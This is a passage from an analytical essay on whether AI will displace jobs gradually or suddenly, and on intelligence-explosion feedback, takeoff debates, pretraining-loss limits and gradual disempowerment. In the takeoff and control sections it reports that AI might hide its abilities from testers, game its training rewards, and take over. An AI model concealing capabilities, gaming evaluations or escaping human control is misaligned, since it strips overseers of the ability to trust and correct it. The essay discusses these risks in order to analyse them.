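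A recession could cause an abrupt change without any of these thresholds if employers react to it together. JPMorgan has warned of this, and Goldman Sachs has looked for it in historical data. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerical work held steady when the economy was growing, but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never returned to its earlier level. Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, and found that employment in them fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

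This is better evidence that jobs could disappear suddenly than an analogy with horses, but it suggests that they would disappear in steps rather than all at once. If the same relationship held for AI, exposed occupations would lose about an extra 16% of their jobs over five years in a recession that raised unemployment by four percentage points. Briggs estimates that AI may eventually displace up to 9% of all workers, a figure he had earlier described as 15 million people over a decade.

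### The case for slow change

Narayanan accepts that AI may transform the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, but he denies that a laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. He takes seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, but argues that even this would not have that effect. He distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. Diffusion, he argues, happens at human speed. His earlier slides illustrate how limited diffusion was when 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

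He also expects jobs to change, with people spending more time checking and supervising. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he compares such a job to a sandwich in which the meat shrinks while the bun grows. The political writer Richard Hanania offers a less flattering explanation of why firms change slowly. "To have people to boss around" is the first reason he lists for why managers might keep unnecessary staff.

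Radiology is the standard example of a job outlasting the automation of its most visible task. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that AI tools became common in medical imaging, but radiologists are now in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists check the patient's history, judge urgency and sign the report.

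According to Steckel and White, about 13 million people worked on American farms in 1910 and about 6 million a century later. The population more than tripled in that time, so farm workers' share of it fell from roughly 14% to 2%. Tractors removed nearly nine-tenths of the horses and mules in four decades. They also helped halve the number of farm workers, but that took a century, and the workers could learn to drive tractors or find other jobs.

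These examples are evidence that change will be slow as long as people have other tasks or jobs to move to. They are weaker evidence about a system that could do those too. Radiologists kept their jobs because AI had left them several tasks, and workers in the ten-task example also keep their jobs until AI can do all ten.

### The figures so far

AI agents have become much better at freelance work, but American unemployment has fallen. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, a much steeper rise than the FutureTech group at MIT had found for short office tasks. Over almost the same period, American unemployment fell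 from 4.5% to 4.0%, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026).

Unemployment did not visibly rise while the score rose sixteenfold. This fits Narayanan's view, but firms have had little time to use the newest models, which would still disappoint a client more often than not. Unemployment is also low partly because the workforce is ageing and immigration has fallen, so the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep people in work. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000.

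Layoffs that companies blame on AI are still few. Goldman counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. American employers lay off about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month, so three and a half years of these cuts amount to about four days of normal layoffs. The monthly figures don't look like the start of a wave either. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 such cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

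Goldman's count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that firms don't refill, and the clearest signs of an effect are in hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They found no widespread job losses. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

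The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The payroll gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. That result can be true alongside the payroll gap, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes work in a shop is still employed. If AI is behind the gap, it has so far led employers to hire steadily fewer entry-level workers, much as farmers stopped replacing their horses.

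### What a calm labour market is evidence of

In his VentureBeat article, Gary Grossman noted that employers had blamed AI for fewer than 17,000 American job losses between May 2023 and September 2024. He asked whether this contradicted the dire forecasts or meant that "we are still in a gradual phase". But any calm period would fit the second reading. Suppose someone thinks a collapse in the 2030s is as likely as not, and that 2026 had a 95% chance of being calm either way. After a calm 2026, they should still think a collapse is as likely as not.

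Forecasts with dates can be checked. Amodei's prediction of 10% to 20% unemployment will have failed if the rate is still near 4% in May 2030. Leicht recognizes that people who expect a later collapse have a harder problem, because their critics will look right for years even if those critics are wrong. He proposes collecting much better data on how firms use AI to replace labour, so that a shift from gradual to sudden change would show up before mass unemployment did.

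The most useful test would be to observe an occupation after AI takes over its last task. If new tasks keep appearing and employment holds, the ten-task example is wrong about that occupation. If employment collapses but the workers soon find other jobs at similar pay, the change is sudden for them but gradual for the economy. Evidence for Leicht's second phase would be experienced workers in many occupations losing their jobs at once while the economy is growing, and failing to find work elsewhere. Growth matters because Goldman's research suggests that a recession would bring heavy job losses even if AI is a normal technology.

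Long-haul trucking may provide an early test of whether jobs will disappear suddenly. Companies already run driverless trucks on some American routes, and the job involves few tasks besides driving. Drivers' employment on those routes, and their pay in whatever work they do next, would be better evidence than another year of low national unemployment.

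## Self-accelerating progress and the loss of human control

Unlike engines, AI systems now do part of the research that improves them, so AI progress may involve feedback as well as thresholds.

### From uranium to AI research

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. A page of its online material, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, uses nuclear fission to explain feedback. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation. Adding uranium raises this factor smoothly from just below one to just above it, without changing how individual atoms behave. But after 1,000 generations, a factor of 0.99 leaves about 0.004% of the original neutrons (0.99^1000), while a factor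 of 1.01 gives about 21,000 times as many (1.01^1000).

The speed of a chain reaction also depends on how long each generation lasts. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the same online material, describes the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started under a university sports stand in December 1942. Fermi raised the factor to 1.0006, and radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000 times. Each doubling took about 1,155 generations, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. This was slow for fission because the reaction still depended on a few neutrons that emerge late. Raising the factor by another 0.65% would have removed that dependence, and the reaction would have grown too fast for anyone to stop.

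For AI research, the corresponding quantity is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky calls this "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Later researchers use *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Once efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work. That doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

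Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go as follows.

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 17 months | 32 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
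| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 25 days |

The best guess for *r* is close to the line between progress that slows down and progress that keeps accelerating, and the range includes both outcomes. Forethought also expects full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times faster at first, with a median of 8, so even a low *r* would allow a burst of progress before the slowdown.

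The estimates of *r* may be too high or too low. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they come from years when computing power was also growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have needed more chips. But the estimates also treat better AI as simply more AI, which could make them too low, since one genius may achieve what no number of mediocre researchers could. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs, which would weaken the feedback if the stock of chips stopped growing. Forethought's Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect is probably small, but he asks AI companies for the data that would settle it.

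Even a high *r* doesn't guarantee a near-vertical curve. In the standard models, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, where *A* is the AI's capability. If *p* is above 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. If building and testing each new system always takes at least a month, growth can be faster than exponential but never vertical.

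### Two views of takeoff

People who expect strong feedback disagree about how much warning it would give. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, defends what he calls a "slow" takeoff. By his definition, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes, world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, when output doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects change to be continuous but still extraordinarily fast. He argues that shortly before anyone can build a powerful machine, someone can build a slightly worse one that is already valuable. He nevertheless gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

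Yudkowsky expects little warning. Regulators may keep useful AI off the market, and an AI system planning to do harm might hide its abilities, so the economy could look normal even if AI's abilities grew smoothly. He also doubts that they will grow smoothly. He points out that a country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't, and that chimpanzees never got partway to the Moon, although their brains are much like smaller versions of ours.

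Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could bring large gains in both. AI companies, he argues, aim directly at usefulness and would already have taken any easy gain. Yudkowsky accepts that this makes some difference, but notes that humans evolved to chip handaxes and outwit each other, and later built nuclear plants with the same brains. Christiano's reply works best for abilities that companies try to produce, and is less reassuring about abilities they don't aim for, such as deceiving the people who test a model.

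Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has debated Yudkowsky, argues against thresholds because people can do whatever AI cannot. If AI can do nine-tenths of a research project, humans do the rest, and the combined team is productive long before AI could manage alone. Yudkowsky's answer, which Astral Codex Ten presents as a reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, is that transistor density doubled every year and a half when humans designed the chips, but minds running a million times faster would not need that long.

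Both arguments can be right. Suppose humans do a tenth of the work at their usual speed and AI does the rest instantly. Research then goes ten times faster. If the human share falls to a hundredth, it goes a hundred times faster, and at zero, humans no longer limit its speed. As with bottleneck tasks in jobs, the last part to be automated matters most. When humans fill the gaps in what AI can do, AI becomes useful gradually, but progress can still accelerate very sharply later.

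Hemingway's line fits Yudkowsky's forecast better than Christiano's. In Astral Codex Ten's description of Yudkowsky's view, an outsider would see nothing much change "and then suddenly, FOOM." Christiano expects a conspicuous middle period when the economy is already growing faster than it ever has. But "suddenly" can mean either rapid but continuous change or an abrupt jump, so people on both sides can quote the line and think they agree. If the change is continuous, governments would have a few years of obviously strange events in which to act, but they would have to prepare for a jump before seeing any such events.

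### Evidence that progress has sped up

In autumn 2026 the testing organisation METR examined whether AI was speeding up AI R&D at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on private company data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. According to Ben Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

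Ajeya Cotra infers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than two times. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. Computing power also drives progress but had not sped up, so algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra settles on about ten times. She warns that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Her result is very sensitive to the starting figure, though. If progress has sped up only 1.4 times, the same steps up to the squaring give about three times the labour.

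Feedback may not explain Anthropic's speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's later speed-up could be the same one-off gain, a year late. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this some support, since it traces an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures to reasoning models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the evidence as a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion, but says it "could still go either way" because a shortage of computing power for experiments may hold progress back.

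OpenAI's figures more directly challenge the premise that the underlying measure improves steadily. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of OpenAI's own code (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

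A forum post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), suggests a more mundane cause, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likewise finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If a backlog is the cause, the line should flatten after one steep stretch, whereas feedback should keep making it steeper, so the next few models should help show which explanation is right. Other measures don't clearly show the same bend. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news item, reports that two broader capability indices stayed on trend. METR tentatively attributes the gap between perplexity and capability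 measures to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

Forecasters draw different conclusions from the same year's events. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, with the mathematics results a major reason for the change. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

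Mathematics is weaker evidence about AI research than Patel's change of mind suggests, because a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing an idea for training AI can take weeks on scarce chips. Still, a one-in-five chance within about two years is a high estimate from the sceptical side of a debate.

### Whether pretraining loss can give a warning

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures because he wants companies to agree on limits. Each would commit not to push loss below a certain level until it had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as the suggested measure, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

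*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's post, in which he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. At 0.70, a model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) is roughly as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on the graph: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

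Fermi also had a smooth measure, and he announced beforehand which movement of the control rod would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. He knew from the theory of fission that the threshold was a multiplication factor of one. Pachocki has no comparable theory for his measure, so he can say roughly when people should look for something new, but not what they should look for.

They may not have long to look. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, OpenAI would have taken about eleven months to cross the 0.02-wide window he names, but at the pace since February it would take about seven weeks.

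Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. He argues that such a limit would ignore the later stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems, and so would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Companies could also use the time they spent waiting at the limit to find better ways of training models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

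In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated that reasoning models anyone can download still improved at a fixed perplexity, about half as fast as the best such models did overall. If that holds for the leading companies' models, which he thinks is far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because they divide text into tokens differently. If a passage has a total loss of 14, a model that splits it into 20 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, and one that splits it into 25 has a loss of 0.56, although both predict the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem but not Kaplan's.

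Tracking loss therefore seems worthwhile as a warning, alongside tests of finished models, but much less reliable as a way to slow development. Even a warning only helps if someone is willing to acknowledge it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. The company said in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

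### Losing control by degrees

People could also lose control of their future without any sudden jump in what AI can do, and without any AI system seizing power or intending harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because they need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. A government that relies on income tax, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and productive. If most of its revenue came from AI companies instead, that reason would weaken, and citizens would have less bargaining power. These losses can reinforce each other, because companies that grow rich through automation can lobby for rules that allow more of it.

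In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one that builds slowly and ends suddenly. In the accumulative case, harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption each do limited damage, but together they weaken society's ability to recover. Eventually, society collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

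Neither argument depends on Hemingway, but Mike Campbell's bankruptcy closely resembles Kasirzadeh's account. His debts correspond to the accumulated harms, and his creditors to the shock. Gradual disempowerment is more like Mike's arrangement with his tailor, whom he paid so that he wouldn't have to see what he owed. It might never have a sudden phase, or people might notice one only when they tried to take back a decision and couldn't.

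A slow loss of control should be easier to stop than a fast one, because people can see harm building up, vote for different policies and switch systems off, as they have often done with polluting industries. But dependence and competition could prevent this. A hospital that has let AI plan its staffing for ten years may have nobody left who knows how to do it, and a company that requires human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. Both might want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to go first.

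Events in autumn 2026 give some support to both sides. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so competition kept the public from seeing evidence about a danger. But OpenAI published its loss figures even though they help its competitors, and Anthropic followed within two weeks. Competition makes correction harder but doesn't rule it out, at least while people still run the companies.

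Expecting continuous progress doesn't mean expecting safety. Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but their argument that superintelligence would kill everyone doesn't depend on one. Christiano, the leading defender of slow takeoff, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His definition of a slow takeoff includes a four-year doubling of economic output, so people could lose control before that warning was complete.
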